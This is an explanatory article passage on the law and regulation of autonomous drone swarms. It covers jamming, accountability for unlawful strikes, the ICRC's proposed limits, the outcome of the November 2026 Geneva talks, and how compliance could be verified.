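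Whether careful limits are enough depends on how much can change between the last human judgment and the attack. Very little can change in a short attack on an isolated target, so careful limits are enough. A swarm that searches a town for an hour may attack vehicles that arrived after the officer approved the mission, among people nobody has seen. In that case, the officer has approved a search and left the decision about each attack to software.

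The treaty also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. An officer who approves strikes on everything the software labels a tank in a town comes close to doing this. The rule was written with area bombing in mind, and drones strike each tank separately and do much less damage in between. But the rule rests on the idea that each target in a populated place needs its own attention, which a blanket approval doesn't give.

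### Who is responsible if the evacuees die?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons. If the attack on the lorries broke the law, the victims' government could demand compensation without having to show which officer or programmer was at fault. The countries at the Geneva talks agreed in 2019 that accountability can't be transferred to machines.

Holding an individual criminally responsible is much harder. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if someone launches it intentionally, knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. The officer in the example expected no civilians. An officer who knew before launch that evacuees used the road every afternoon would be in a different position.

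Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent crimes that they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing. This doctrine is hard to apply to drones, because a drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the doctrine would cover an officer who approved a tank formation as a target if the formation scattered and the swarm then unlawfully attacked tanks.

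Other people may have contributed more to the deaths than the officer. A programmer may have written a timer that failed, an official may have waived the review that would have found the fault, or a general may have ordered attacks despite warnings about jamming. Each can blame someone else, and perhaps none of them knew enough to be guilty of a crime. Critics call this an accountability gap.

The gap also exists outside autonomous weapons. Crashes caused by a faulty aircraft part involve many people, few of whom are criminals, yet investigators can still find out what failed. Military law can punish negligence that falls short of a war crime. The American directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care, which gives a disciplinary hearing a standard to apply.

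Jamming makes evidence for such a hearing scarce. The Senate draft would require records of how a weapon chose its targets, but a jammed drone can't transmit its records, and a single-use drone usually destroys them when it explodes. An army could keep a copy of the software and of the limits the officer set before launch. Investigators could then establish what the officer authorised, even if they couldn't reconstruct what the drone detected.

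### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC would allow others under restrictions it set out in 2021.

Under the ICRC's proposal, permitted autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank or a radar. A lorry is civilian until an army uses it for a military purpose, and a camera may not detect the difference. The ICRC would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can still judge a specific attack. It would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

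The limits on duration, area and scale work together. Suppose civilians arrive at a target once every four hours on average. The chance that some arrive within ten minutes of the officer's last look is about 4%, and within an hour it is about 22%. If the swarm has ten such targets spread over a wide area, the chance that civilians arrive at one or more of them within the hour is about 92%. A treaty that restricted only the area or only the duration would leave much of this risk.

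Jamming conflicts most directly with the requirement that a person be able to intervene and switch off the weapon. If this must be possible at every moment, no swarm could lawfully attack out of contact, even one hunting an isolated warship. A looser reading would accept weapons that stop by themselves when contact ends. That would keep most of the protection, since a swarm that stops within a minute or two can't do much unsupervised. It would also be easier for major military powers to accept, though an enemy could still end their attacks by jamming.

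The ban on targeting people would have a large effect in Ukraine, where drones attack soldiers every day. It would prevent drones from searching a trench for people by themselves, but an operator could still choose a soldier as a target and let the drone steer itself, because a person would have made the choice. The ICRC's concern is understandable because soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected, and a camera may not detect that a man lying on the ground is hurt.

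### What the 2026 talks decided

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

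Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to obstruct stricter limits.

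The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026 (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC called the compromise a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

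Both reactions are reasonable. The convention's members have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument rather than only discuss the subject, but the countries that resisted binding rules this year can do so again in 2028.

The supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no country has a veto. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after talks under the convention produced only restrictions. The resulting ban has more than 150 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage other countries from buying them, but it might not affect the armies most likely to fight with swarms under jamming.

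### Could anyone check the limits?

An army could build most of the ICRC's limits into software, but with very different degrees of confidence:

| Limit | What the drone needs | How well the army's own testers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A clock | Very well |
| Scale | A count of attacks | Very well if each drone can attack only once |
| Area | Its true position | Only as well as it navigates when jammed |
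| Type of target | Reliable recognition | Only statistically, for conditions like those tested |
| No civilians present | Detection of people, including those out of sight | Poorly |

An officer can limit the scale of a swarm's attacks by limiting the number of warheads it carries. Twelve drones with one warhead each can make at most 12 attacks, whatever the software does. A rule that the whole swarm may make no more than 12 attacks would be unreliable under jamming, because separated groups can't keep a common count.

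In the mines protocol, the convention's members have already accepted numerical limits for a weapon that is out of contact, since nobody supervises a mine after it is laid. The protocol requires certain mines to destroy themselves within 30 days and allows no more than one in ten to fail. A backup must also deactivate the mine, so that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A protocol on swarms could likewise require that a drone's permission to attack end within a fixed time after the last valid message, and set a maximum failure rate.

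Checking another country's compliance is much harder. An inspector can measure a missile or count launchers, but a drone with a ten-minute limit looks the same as one without. A government could show the inspector the approved software and install a different version the next day. It would also have good reason to refuse inspection, since the code would reveal how to defeat the swarm.

Cryptography might help investigators a little after a suspicious attack. Before deployment, a government could deposit a digital fingerprint of its software, which is a short number calculated from the code that changes if anyone alters the code. Investigators could then calculate the fingerprint of the software in a recovered drone and compare the two. A match would show that the army used the version it declared, without the government having to publish the code in advance. It wouldn't show that the declared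 version was safe. Investigators would also need a readable computer from the wreckage, and an army worried about the enemy capturing its software would normally encrypt that software.
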